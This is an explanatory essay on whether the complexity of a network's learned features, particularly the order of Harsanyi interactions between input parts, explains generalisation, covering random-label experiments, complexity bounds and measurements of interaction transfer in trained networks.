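# Does the complexity of a network's features explain how well it generalises?

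## What has to be explained

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In classification, it takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a score for each of several classes. The class with the highest score is its answer. Training starts with random weights and a set of examples whose labels are already known. An algorithm, usually stochastic gradient descent, goes through the examples in small batches and adjusts each weight slightly to bring the scores closer to the labels. Training is useful only if the network also classifies new examples correctly, an ability called generalisation.

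Neural networks generalise better than classical statistics would lead us to expect, and no explanation is generally accepted. One family of explanations appeals to the complexity of a network's features. On this view, the patterns a network learns carry over to new data if they combine two or three parts of the input, but mostly do not if they combine twenty. Rival explanations attribute good generalisation to small weights or to the simplicity of the function as a whole. Comparing these explanations is hard, partly because "generalises well" can refer to two measures that can give conflicting results.

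### Training error, test error and the gap

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines the standard terms. Training error is the share of training examples that a model gets wrong. True risk is the probability that the model gets a new example from the same source wrong. Nobody can compute the true risk, because nobody has the whole source, so practitioners keep some labelled examples out of training and measure the error on those, called the test error. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes (aeroplanes, cats, ships and so on), has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

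The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. It measures how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data, not how well it does on new data. Suppose model A gets 10% of its training examples and 12% of its test examples wrong, while model B gets 0% and 8% wrong. A has the smaller gap, at 2 points compared with 8, but B is more useful because it makes a third fewer mistakes on new examples. Even a model that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" has a gap of zero, because it is wrong on 90% of both the training and the test images.

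Modern networks often reach a training error of zero, and then the gap and the test error are the same number. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, point out that splitting the test error into training error plus gap achieves nothing in such cases: explaining the gap is exactly as hard as explaining the test error. They also showed how harmless a large gap can be. They trained networks on 50,000 synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, going through the set 100 times, and trained identical networks for the same number of steps on 5 million images, each seen once. The networks that reused their images had large gaps. Their test error was nevertheless close to that of the networks that never saw an image twice, and across 500 randomly chosen architectures the two test results were often within 3 points of each other. (For these comparisons Nakkiran and colleagues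 used a "soft" error, which counts the probability a network puts on wrong classes, and stopped training once the training error fell to 1%.)

Noise in the labels also limits how small the gap can be. If the labels are partly random, so that even the best possible classifier would be wrong on a share *q* of examples, then a network with zero training error has a gap of at least *q*. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that more data cannot remove this limit.

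A model overfits when it captures accidents of the training examples that new examples do not share, so its training error is low but its test error is high. It underfits when it is too crude to capture the real regularities. The classical remedy for overfitting is to limit capacity, a measure of how many different labellings a class of models can fit. For a neural network, the class contains every function that some setting of the weights produces. A straight line can separate points on a sheet of paper into two groups in only a limited number of ways, whereas a sufficiently wiggly curve can produce any grouping. Capacity differs from the number of adjustable parameters. The family of curves sin(*αx*) has only one parameter, *α*, but infinite capacity. When capacity is small relative to the number of training examples, theorems guarantee that, with high probability, every model in the class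 has a training error close to its expected error on new examples.

The word "feature" has no settled meaning. Here it means a pattern in the input that changes the model's output, but the kind of pattern differs between accounts. In one account, a feature is a set of image patches that jointly affect the score, and in another it is a wave of a certain frequency. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, use "feature vector" in a different sense, to mean the list of activations that an input produces at one layer of the network.

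### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) set the terms of the modern debate with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the label of every CIFAR-10 training image with a class picked at random, so one photograph of a ship might be labelled "frog" and the next "truck". They then trained standard networks on this data with the same settings as for the true labels. Hardt and Recht (2021) explain in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that with *k* classes, a model trained on random labels should get no more than 1/*k* of the test images right, because no statistical relation connects the training labels to the test labels. For CIFAR-10 that means 10%.

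Training did not stall, and it took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. The table gives accuracies in per cent for three of the networks, all trained without regularisers, which are techniques that discourage a network from fitting its data too closely. Inception and AlexNet are designed for images, and the third is a plain network with three hidden layers.

| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
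|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | true | 100.0 | 85.75 | 14.25 |
| Inception (small version) | random | 100.0 | 9.78 | 90.22 |
| AlexNet (small version) | true | 100.0 | 76.07 | 23.93 |
| AlexNet (small version) | random | 99.82 | 9.86 | 89.96 |
| Plain network, 3 × 512 units | true | 100.0 | 52.39 | 47.61 |
| Plain network, 3 × 512 units | random | 100.0 | 10.48 | 89.52 |

The result held at a larger scale. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and had a test accuracy of 0.11%. The same network without regularisers reached a test accuracy of 59.80% when trained on the true labels. The networks also fitted the original labels when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random noise. When they randomised only a fraction of the labels, training accuracy stayed perfect while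 test error rose steadily with the fraction, so the networks were learning whatever real signal remained and memorising the rest.

The two Inception runs share the architecture, the 1,649,402 weights, the optimiser and the images, so any quantity that depends only on these takes the same value in both. The gap was 14 points in one run and 90 in the other. An upper bound on the gap that holds for both runs must therefore be at least 90 points, which is useless in a ten-class task because blind guessing has an error rate of only 90%. The experiment thus ruled out explanations that consider only what a network could fit. The clearest case is Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity. It is the average, over random assignments of +1 and −1 to the training inputs, of the closest agreement that any function in the class can reach. The experiment comes close to measuring it directly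 and gives a value of roughly 1, the maximum. A similar argument rules out the VC dimension, the best-known measure of capacity. It also applies to uniform stability, which measures how much the result of training can change when one swaps a single example, because uniform stability is a property of the training algorithm and does not depend on the labels.

All three architectures memorise random labels almost perfectly, but their test accuracy on true labels ranges from 52% to 86%. We therefore cannot tell a good architecture from a poor one by its ability to memorise.

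The experiment also rules out an explanation by effective capacity, meaning the size of the class of functions that gradient descent actually reaches, as opposed to the enormous class that a network can express. That explanation was reasonable before the experiment, but Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if training could reach only a small class, random labels would have produced a high training error. Regularisers do not save the capacity account either. With data augmentation and weight decay, Inception's test accuracy on true labels was 89.05%, only about three points above the figure in the table. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labelling of *n* inputs that consist of *d* numbers each. For CIFAR-10 as they prepared it, that is about 102,000 weights, and the smallest network they trained had 1.2 million.

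The experiment does not refute the classical theorems, which are mathematically proven. They require small capacity for a guarantee that holds for every data source, but a model from a huge class may still do well on a particular source. The argument also doesn't apply to measures that depend on the trained network and its labels, because these measures can differ between the two runs. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention bounds based on margins (how far the score of the correct class exceeds that of the best wrong one) as a type that the argument does not rule out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a longer list of what an informative statement could use: margins, norms, compression, priors, the geometry of the data and the bias of the algorithm.

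Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disputes that any rethinking was necessary. He obtained the same behaviour from a Gaussian process, a far older method, which fitted noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalised reasonably. He even obtained it from a polynomial of order 150, by adding a penalty that grows with the order of each term. Such a polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve and uses its high-order terms only when the data require them, as pure noise does. The negative result still holds, but these examples make it much less strange. The ability to fit noise need not harm generalisation if something guides the choice among the many functions that fit the data, and the dispute is over what that something is.

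### Bound, prediction, cause

The claim that complexity explains generalisation can mean any of three things. This distinction follows *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), which describes three ways of testing a complexity measure and the problems with each.

**A bound** is a guarantee. It typically has the form

gap ≤ *C* √((*d*(*f*) + log(1/*δ*)) / *n*),

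where *d*(*f*) is the complexity of the trained model *f*, *n* the number of training examples, *δ* the probability that the guarantee fails and *C* a constant. Take *C* as 1 and leave out *δ* for a rough idea of the sizes. With 50,000 examples, a complexity of 500 keeps the gap under 10 points. Put Inception's 1.65 million weights in place of *d*(*f*) and the ceiling is 574 points, which is true of every model and informative about none. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, and Jiang and colleagues judged almost all the bounds of their day vacuous for realistic networks. Later work has produced tighter ones. Li and Xu derive a bound in which the complexity depends on how many directions the activations at each layer really occupy, though the version that one can compute from the training data alone rests on a condition whose verification they leave as an open problem.

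Bounds for individual models also generally require a prior, a weighting of all possible models fixed before anyone sees the data. The bounds are tight only if training produces a model to which the prior gave weight. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the link between a model's simplicity and generalisation then depends on an assumption about the data. They know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of a single model to good generalisation in the way that capacity theorems do for classes of models.

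**A prediction** is a correlation across networks. Researchers train many networks, compute the measure for each, and check whether those with lower complexity have smaller gaps. A third factor can produce such a correlation. Jiang and colleagues imagine a measure that records a network's depth and is otherwise random. In their collection of networks, it would reach a rank correlation of 0.362 with the gap (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none) because depth affects the gap. When they compared only networks that differ in one training setting at a time and averaged over the settings, the figure fell to 0.11. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, require a measure to predict acceptably in every setting under study, since a good average can hide total failure in some of them. Shuofeng Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization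 measures for deep learning are fragile*, also require that a small change to the learning rate or the optimiser that hardly affects the test error should hardly affect the measure. For several popular measures, such a change reverses the trend.

A cause is something one can intervene on. If complexity is the cause, lowering it while holding everything else fixed should improve performance on new data. Dziugaite and colleagues give a simple example of a quantity that bounds a model's true risk without causing it. A support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest training points. Its true risk can be bounded using the norm, or length, of its weight vector. But doubling every weight after training doubles the norm without changing any of the machine's answers. The norm is small when the data are easy to separate, so a small norm indicates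 good generalisation but does not produce it.

Interventions on real networks are harder to interpret. The usual method is to add a penalty on the complexity measure to the training objective. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why a null result proves little: the penalty may make training itself harder, or gradient descent may already have been keeping the measure low without it. A positive result can also mislead. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used extra training terms to steer networks towards joint effects of two input parts, either those that appear when few other parts are visible or those that appear when many are. The networks steered towards the first kind generalised better but fitted the training data less well. Such an intervention can shrink the gap between training and test error by raising the training error, as in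 model A above, so one has to check the test error before crediting the intervention with an improvement.

### The positions

*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Quanshi Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) defends the view based on interaction order. On this view, a network's output is a sum of contributions from sets of input parts, and the contributions of small sets carry over to new data more often than those of large sets.

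In the view based on degree or frequency, a network's function can be written as a sum of standard terms, and the network generalises well because it is biased towards terms that involve few variables or vary slowly across the input.

On the computational view, the important property of a feature is how much computation a network needs to extract it, and networks favour features that need little.

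According to the view based on margins and norms, a network generalises when it separates the classes by a wide margin with small weights, an explanation that makes no reference to features.

Wilson holds that, among the functions that fit the data, training favours those with a short overall description, regardless of how many inputs their parts combine.

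## Interaction order: definition and argument

The account based on interaction order comes from a group around Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. For each input, such as a photograph, the group splits the network's output into contributions from sets of input parts. The split is exact, and anyone can check it by hand on a small example. The group also claims that contributions from large sets carry over to new inputs less often than those from small sets. This claim rests on experiments and on a theorem about noisy inputs.

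### Masking and the Harsanyi formula

To measure what a set of parts contributes, the group masks parts of the input and records how the score changes. Masking a part means replacing it with a baseline value that is supposed to carry no information. In *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023; DNN stands for deep neural network), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues use each input variable's average over all samples as its baseline. In the latest statement of the account, a 2026 paper, Quanshi Zhang and colleagues mask part of an image by overwriting a block of activations at an early layer of the network with a fixed vector. In text, they replace a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, with a baseline embedding. Masked inputs are artificial, and the choice of baseline can affect the result.

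The score *v* is usually the log odds of the correct class, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to that class. It is 0 at a probability of 50% and about 4.6 at 99%. The contribution of a set *S* is then

*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) *v*(*x_T*).

The sum runs over all subsets *T* of *S*, including the empty set and *S* itself. |*S*| is the number of parts in *S*, and *x_T* is the input with everything outside *T* masked. Game theorists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1963 for games in which players earn a payoff together. Here the input parts are the players and the score is the payoff. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) describes the dividend as the additional benefit that a set's members produce by collaborating, beyond what they achieve individually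 or in smaller groups.

Suppose a face detector receives an image with three parts: the eyes (*a*), the nose (*b*) and the mouth (*c*). For each set of parts, the table gives the detector's score when only those parts are visible, and the contribution that the formula assigns to the set.

| Visible parts | Score *v* | Contribution *I* |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| *a* | 1 | 1 |
| *b* | 0 | 0 |
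| *c* | 0 | 0 |
| *a*, *b* | 3 | 2 |
| *a*, *c* | 1 | 0 |
| *b*, *c* | 0 | 0 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 6 | 3 |

The score is 3 when the eyes and nose are visible, 1 when only the eyes are and 0 when only the nose is, so the pair contributes *I*(*ab*) = 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2. For the whole face, the formula gives *I*(*abc*) = 6 − 3 − 1 − 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 3. The contributions of the eyes (1), the pair (2) and the whole face (3) add up to the full score of 6.

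The order of an interaction is the number of parts in its set, so the three contributions have orders 1, 2 and 3. Order need not match how complex people find a pattern. Zhou and colleagues compare a small ball in an image with a large one. People recognise both equally easily, but the large ball has a higher order because it covers more pixels, all of which must have the right colour.

The contributions also reproduce the score for every masked version of the input. The score with only the eyes and nose visible is the sum of the contributions of the sets that lie wholly within them, 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. The group calls this property universal matching. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) proves that the Harsanyi dividend is the only measure that has it. This is because the scores determine the contributions one at a time, starting from the smallest sets.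 The score with everything masked fixes the contribution of the empty set, each single-part score fixes one more, and every larger set adds one equation with one new unknown.

We learn little about a network from universal matching, because it holds for any list of eight scores, even random numbers, and therefore for untrained networks as well as trained ones. Interactions are informative only if a few of them account for nearly all of the output.

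The dividends can also be converted into Shapley values, a popular measure of how much each input part matters. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, show that each set's dividend is shared equally among its parts. In the example, the eyes receive 1 + 2/2 + 3/3 = 3, the nose 2 and the mouth 1. The Shapley value does not preserve the order of the interactions, which the generalisation argument depends on.

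Ten parts have 1,024 subsets, so a complete calculation runs the network 1,024 times for each input. Twenty parts would require more than a million runs, so most of the experiments use about ten. For photographs, Quanshi Zhang and colleagues divide an early layer into 25 blocks and select the ten with the largest average activation. The other 15 blocks always stay visible. In these experiments, an interaction of order 10 involves all the selected blocks, and any pattern inside a single block counts as order 1, however intricate it is.

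### OR interactions and the sparse fit

The Harsanyi formula treats every contribution as an AND, which appears only when all parts of the set are visible. Li and Zhang's example is the sentence "sit down and take it easy", in which "take", "it" and "easy" mean "calm down" only together. Other patterns work as an OR. In a film review that contains "boring" and "disappointing", either word is enough to make the review negative.

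An OR can be expressed through ANDs, but it takes more terms. For two parts that are each either present (1) or absent (0), *x* OR *y* equals *x* + *y* − *xy*, which is three AND terms. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, discuss a network that recognises the sky whenever at least one of many patches is blue. With ten patches, this simple rule becomes 1,023 AND interactions, one of them of order 10, so measuring only ANDs would make the network look very complicated.

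Li and Zhang therefore add a formula for OR interactions. It has the same form as the Harsanyi formula, except that the parts in *T* are now the masked ones and the whole sum changes sign:

*I*_or(*S*) = −Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) *v*(*x* with only *T* masked).

This measure, too, is the only one that reproduces all the masked scores using ORs alone. Real networks presumably mix the two kinds, so the group splits each score into an AND share, *v*/2 + *γ*, and an OR share, *v*/2 − *γ*, with a separate adjustable number *γ* for each masked version of the input. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, state that every choice of *γ* reproduces the scores exactly. The scores alone therefore do not determine which interactions a network has.

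Quanshi Zhang and colleagues prefer the sparsest description, so they choose the values of *γ* that minimise the sum of the absolute sizes of all contributions. This penalty, known as the Lasso, tends to push weak contributions to exactly zero. In the face example, a description by ANDs alone needs three contributions with a total size of 6. A description by ORs alone needs seven, with a total size of 28, because large positive and negative terms cancel, so the fit uses ANDs. They also tolerate a mismatch of 2% of the average difference between the scores of a full input and a fully masked one, which removes further weak terms.

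Sparsity does not always determine a unique set of interactions. Chen and colleagues ran the fit twice on the same BERT language model and the same sentences, from different starting values of *γ*, and kept the 100 strongest interactions each time. Only 21% of the interactions appeared in both results, which is a reason for caution about any single interaction the method reports. The generalisation argument requires only that the fits agree on how much strength lies at each order, which they could still do.

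### When few interactions suffice

In experiments from August 2026, Quanshi Zhang and colleagues applied the fit to image classifiers, language models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, and PointNet, which classifies three-dimensional objects. For the image and language models, each input had 2,048 candidate interactions, counting ANDs and ORs. The group calls interactions that exceed a small threshold salient. The average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 depending on the model, and larger models did not have noticeably more. Using only the 100 strongest interactions, the researchers reproduced the scores of all masked inputs with an *R*² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match.

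This is impressive compression. It shows that about a thousand outputs per input contain little independent information, at least when the input is divided into ten coarse parts. However, the *R*² does not test prediction, because the researchers fitted the interactions to the same masked scores they later compared them with.

Ren and colleagues earlier proved a limit on the number of salient interactions under three assumptions. The first is that interactions above some order have no effect. The second is that the average score rises as more parts become visible. The third is that when masking reduces the number of visible parts from *m* to *m*′, the average score stays at or above (*m*′/*m*)^*p* times its previous value, for some constant *p*. With *p* = 1, halving the number of visible parts leaves at least half the average score; with *p* = 1.5, it leaves at least 35%. If positive and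 negative contributions do not cancel too much, the limit grows roughly like a power of the number of parts, whereas the number of possible sets doubles with each additional part.

They checked the assumptions on 1,000 sentences with three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B. The average score rose steadily with the number of visible words for 85% to 90% of the sentences, and *p* was between about 0.9 and 1.5. The models had an average of 29 to 51 salient interactions out of 1,024, while the theoretical limits averaged 184 to 293. Sentences that violated the rising-score assumption had more salient interactions, 43 to 80 on average, but these were still few, so sparsity does not require the assumption.

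The 2026 proof drops the assumption that high-order interactions vanish, which was hard to reconcile with the theory that they cause overfitting. It requires only that the average score rises smoothly with the number of visible parts. The number of salient interactions is then at most *M*/(*ηε*). Here *ε* is the smallest size that counts as salient, *M* is the least total strength that can reproduce the average scores after contributions of the same order offset one another, and *η* is the fraction of total strength that survives this offsetting. If *M* is 1, the size of the full score, and *ε* is 0.02, then the limit is 133 interactions when *η* is 0.376, the average that the researchers found for language models. If *η* were 0.01, the limit would be 5,000, which is more than the number of candidate interactions. The researchers measured *η* in trained networks rather than deriving it, so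 the proof explains sparsity only where offsetting is limited.

Some functions have no sparse description of this kind. Ren and colleagues mention tasks such as deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. If the score is 1 when the number of visible parts is odd and 0 when it is even, every non-empty set has an AND contribution, whose size doubles with each added part and reaches 512 for a set of ten. Random noise in the output has a similar effect. The contribution of *S* combines 2^|*S*| scores, so if each score has an independent error, the variance of the contribution is 2^|*S*| times that of a single score, or 1,024 times at order 10. Small irregularities in a network's output can therefore look like strong high-order interactions, which is one reason the fit needs a tolerance.

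### Two definitions of a generalisable interaction

Zhou and colleagues define generalisation for all the interactions of one order together. For one trained network and one class, they average the effect of each set of that order over the training examples and, separately, over the test examples. They compare the two lists of averages using the Jaccard similarity, which divides the overlap of the lists by their combined extent. Suppose there are two sets, with average effects of 2 and −1 in training and 1 and −1 in the test data. The overlap is 1 + 1 = 2, the combined extent is 2 + 1 = 3, and the similarity is 0.67. If the second effect were +1 in the test data, it would not overlap with the training effect of −1, and the similarity would fall to 0.25.

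This definition requires each set to mean the same thing in every example. That requirement is reasonable for the columns of a census table or for centred handwritten digits, which Zhou and colleagues used. It is harder to meet for photographs, where a ship may appear in any corner. Averaging can also hide variation. An interaction that helps on half of the examples and hurts equally on the other half has an average effect of zero in both lists.

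In *Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assess whether each interaction generalises, without searching the test set for other appearances of it. They train a second network, the baseline network, on the test data. An interaction that the original network has on a given input counts as generalisable if the baseline network also has it on that input, above the same threshold and with the same sign. The transfer rate is the share of interaction strength that is generalisable. In their measurements, it falls as interaction order rises.

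The check relies on the baseline network having learned the patterns in the test data. A network trained once on limited data may miss some of them by chance. He et al. therefore also tried several baseline networks and accepted an interaction if at least one of them had it. This rule can only raise the share of interactions counted as generalisable, and with enough baseline networks some matches will be accidental.

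Neither definition refers to errors. The score is the log odds of the correct class, so a negative interaction pushes the network away from the right answer. If the baseline network has the same negative interaction, it counts as generalisable, although it makes both networks worse. A high transfer rate therefore does not guarantee a low test error. Classification also depends on the sum of the contributions, so a network can classify an example correctly because of one strong interaction that transfers, even if the others do not.

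Chen and colleagues use "generalisable" in yet another sense, to describe interactions that can be extracted from several networks trained for the same task. Their method fits the networks jointly and, for each set of parts, penalises only the strongest effect across the networks. The same interaction in the other networks adds no further penalty, so the method favours shared interactions by design. Shared interactions may still not generalise to new data, because networks trained on the same examples may learn the same accidental patterns.

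### Context order

The word "order" has a second meaning in the group's work, and the two are easy to confuse. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, study the joint effect of two parts, *i* and *j*, while some other parts, the context *S*, remain visible:

Δ*v*(*i*, *j*, *S*) = *v*(*S* with *i* and *j*) − *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S* with *j*) + *v*(*S*).

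They average this joint effect over all contexts of exactly *m* parts and call *m* the order, which is called the context order here. In the face example, the joint effect of eyes and nose is 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2 when the mouth is masked (context order 0) and 6 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 5 when the mouth is visible (context order 1).

The 5 is the sum of *I*(*ab*) = 2 and *I*(*abc*) = 3. In general, the joint effect of a pair in a given context is the sum of the AND contributions of the pair itself and of every larger set made up of the pair and parts of that context. A contribution of order 2 therefore appears at every context order. If an image had ten parts and its only interaction were between two of them, with a contribution of 2, that pair would have a joint effect of 2 whether none or all of the other eight parts were visible. So a strong effect at high context order does not prove that the network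 combines many parts.

This explains how two findings from the same group can both be true. Deng and colleagues found that networks have strong pair effects at low and high context orders and weak ones in between. They later extended this finding to language and point-cloud models in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*. Zhou and colleagues, who counted AND interactions, found more salient ones at middle orders than at either end. Middle orders have more candidates, since ten parts form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one.

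### The noise theorem

Zhou and colleagues give a mathematical reason why high-order interactions should generalise poorly. They write the network's output as a Taylor series around the baseline, a sum of terms that multiply together the input variables' distances from their baseline values. The interaction of a set *S* consists of the terms that contain every variable in *S* and no other variables. They then add random noise to the input and ask how much such a term fluctuates.

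The simplest case is a term with one factor for each variable. Scale it so that every factor equals 1 on the clean input, and let the noise have a standard deviation of *r*, measured relative to the distance between the input and the baseline. Each factor becomes 1 + *rz*, where *z* is a standard normal random number. Its mean is 1 and the mean of its square is 1 + *r*². The noise in different variables is independent, so the means of the squares multiply, and the product has mean 1 and variance

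(1 + *r*²)^|*S*| − 1.

For *r* = 0.3 the variance is 1.09^|*S*| − 1, or 0.09 at order 1, 0.54 at order 5 and 1.37 at order 10. At order 10 the standard deviation, 1.17, is larger than the mean. Terms that contain a variable more than once fluctuate even more.

The theorem covers single terms, but an interaction is a weighted sum of many terms. Zhou and colleagues argue that the terms of one interaction are roughly positively correlated, so their sum should behave the same way, but they do not prove this. They also assume that all variables are equally far from their baselines, and they acknowledge that real images vary in texture and shape as well as through random noise. Many networks are piecewise linear, so strictly speaking they have no higher derivatives from which to build the series. Ren and colleagues, who use the same expansion, replace the derivatives with finite differences.

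When the noise is small, the variance grows exponentially but slowly. With *r* = 0.1, the variance at order 10 is 0.105, hardly more than the 0.10 that proportional growth from order 1 would give. An interaction can also have a large variance and still rarely reverse its effect. With *r* = 0.3, a single factor is negative about once in 2,300 cases, and a product of ten factors is negative in about 0.4% of cases. Most of the extra variance comes from occasional very large values.

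In tests on trained networks, Zhou and colleagues found that the variance of interaction effects under Gaussian noise grew roughly exponentially with order. Under adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to mislead the network, the share of salient interactions that changed sign also increased with order. These results agree with the theorem, but they would be weaker evidence for it if part of the growth came from the Harsanyi formula itself, which combines twice as many scores with each additional part.

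The theorem shows that high-order terms are more sensitive to noise in the input, relative to their size. This does not by itself show that they generalise worse, because test photographs show new scenes rather than noisy copies of training photographs. An interaction fails on a new scene if its pattern was an accident of the training set. For example, if every training image of a ship had the same watermark in one corner, the watermark would produce an interaction of order 1 that survived a good deal of noise but was useless on ships without it. High-order interactions can also generalise well. If a form is valid only when ten boxes are ticked, the correct rule is an interaction of order 10, and it works on every new form that is filled in cleanly. To infer poor generalisation from noise sensitivity, one must also assume that the differences between training and test examples resemble independent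 noise in each part of the input.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that high-order interactions are harder to learn and therefore less likely to generalise. They trained a small network on inputs of ten binary variables to output 1 when all the variables in a chosen set were 1, and 0 otherwise. When the set was small, the network usually learned the interaction directly. When it was large, the network first learned a mixture of low-order interactions, then moved to higher orders and only gradually lost the wrong ones. The experiment supports the claim that high-order interactions are harder to learn, but it cannot test whether they generalise less well, because the training data contained all 1,024 possible inputs and left no unseen ones for testing.

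## Interaction order: measurements in trained networks

The noise theorem gives a reason to expect high-order interactions to generalise badly. Since 2023, Quanshi Zhang and various co-authors have tested this on trained networks. Their most recent experiments are the most direct, because they check interactions one at a time.

### Transfer rates

In August 2026, Quanshi Zhang and colleagues reported transfer rates for VGG-16, a standard image classifier with 16 layers. They split the training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, into two halves and trained one network on each. The second half served as the test data. For each image they examined, they extracted the salient interactions from both networks. An interaction in the first network counted as generalisable if it was also salient in the second and had the same sign.

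After 256 epochs (passes through the training data), more than 70% of the interaction strength at order 1 transferred, compared with 32.75% at order 6. Across all orders, 42.7% of the positive strength and 31.6% of the negative strength transferred. After 8 epochs, most of the strength was at orders 1 and 2, and it already transferred well.

This steep decline has several possible causes. The two networks have the same architecture and the same amount of data from the same source, so swapping their roles should give similar rates. A low rate may therefore mean that the first network learned accidents of its half of the data, or equally that the second network missed a real regularity. An interaction also fails the check if its effect in the second network is just below the threshold. If individual high-order effects are weaker, more of them will fail for this reason alone. Measurement noise,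 which grows with order, also makes more of them fail.

Chance agreement probably differs between orders too. Suppose 60% of the candidates at some order have a salient positive effect in the second network. A positive interaction in the first network would then have a match 60% of the time even if the two networks had nothing else in common. This share may well be high at order 1, where there are only ten blocks and uncovering part of an object usually helps. It is almost certainly low at order 6, where there are 210 possible sets and few interactions are salient at all. The real difference between the two orders may therefore be smaller than the measured one. A transfer rate of one third at order 6 is also probably far above chance, so many of these complex interactions reflect something real in the photographs.

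The result comes from one pair of networks on one dataset. In *Towards the Three-Phase Dynamics of Generalization Power of a DNN*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had applied the same check to more networks: four image classifiers on Tiny-ImageNet, one on photographs of birds, and four language models on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. High-order interactions transferred less than low-order ones in most cases. The paper is an unfinished draft, with placeholders for some captions and appendix references. It also states that the researchers had not yet tested models with more than 1 billion weights, although it lists experiments on models with 1.7 and 8 billion.

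Quanshi Zhang and colleagues also compared language models from different developers, pairing Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They gave both models in a pair the same prompts and analysed the next word or word fragment to which both assigned the highest probability. The models again had most in common at orders 1 and 2. The researchers drew no strong conclusions about orders 8 to 10, where interactions were very rare. These comparisons are weaker evidence about generalisation, because language models are trained on overlapping text and may have learned the same accidental patterns.

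The researchers also tested whether the same interactions appear in different inputs. For a network that detects glasses, they divided each of 50 photographs of people wearing glasses into nine facial parts. The 100 most frequent interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in an average photograph. For a different network and 100 three-dimensional models of motorbikes, the figure was 68.7%. The researchers seem to have compiled each list from the same examples they tested it on, which would raise both figures. The experiment shows that interactions recur within a class, but it does not compare interactions of different orders.

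### Earlier evidence

Zhou and colleagues provided the first evidence in 2023. Using the similarity measure described above, they compared the average effect of each set of input parts between training and test examples. They tested plain seven-layer networks on census records and television news data, and three image classifiers on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The training and test averages were usually more similar for low-order interactions than for high-order ones. In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, Junpeng Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern on MNIST and on three collections of photographs, using ten classes from each.

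A low similarity is hard to interpret when the averages are small. If a set has no consistent effect in either the training or the test examples, both averages are close to zero and are mostly sampling noise. Two long lists of such noise, with the same spread, have a similarity of about 0.17. A network could therefore have a low similarity at high orders because it hardly uses them, rather than because it is overfitting.

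Zhou and colleagues tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and the networks for census and news data, and found that adversarial perturbations reverse high-order interactions more often than low-order ones. They included every interaction at least 5% as strong as the strongest one. The share that changes sign does not distinguish well between interactions that reverse and interactions that disappear, because an effect close to zero is about equally likely to be positive or negative. An adversary also chooses the most damaging change, whereas the differences between ordinary test examples and training examples are not chosen to do damage.

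In a third experiment, the researchers trained AlexNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-11 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after corrupting 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30% of the training labels. The more wrong labels there were, the stronger the high-order interactions became and the later the networks settled on their final low-order interactions.

Junpeng Zhang and colleagues gave 0.17% of the training examples a wrong label, which is about 100 of the 60,000 images in MNIST. On these examples the networks used interactions of much higher order than on correctly labelled ones. This makes sense. When a photograph of a ship is labelled as a frog, any few parts of it still look like parts of other ships, which the network has learned to label correctly. The network can only make an exception for this photograph by recognising a combination of parts that no other ship has, and such a combination is likely to be large.

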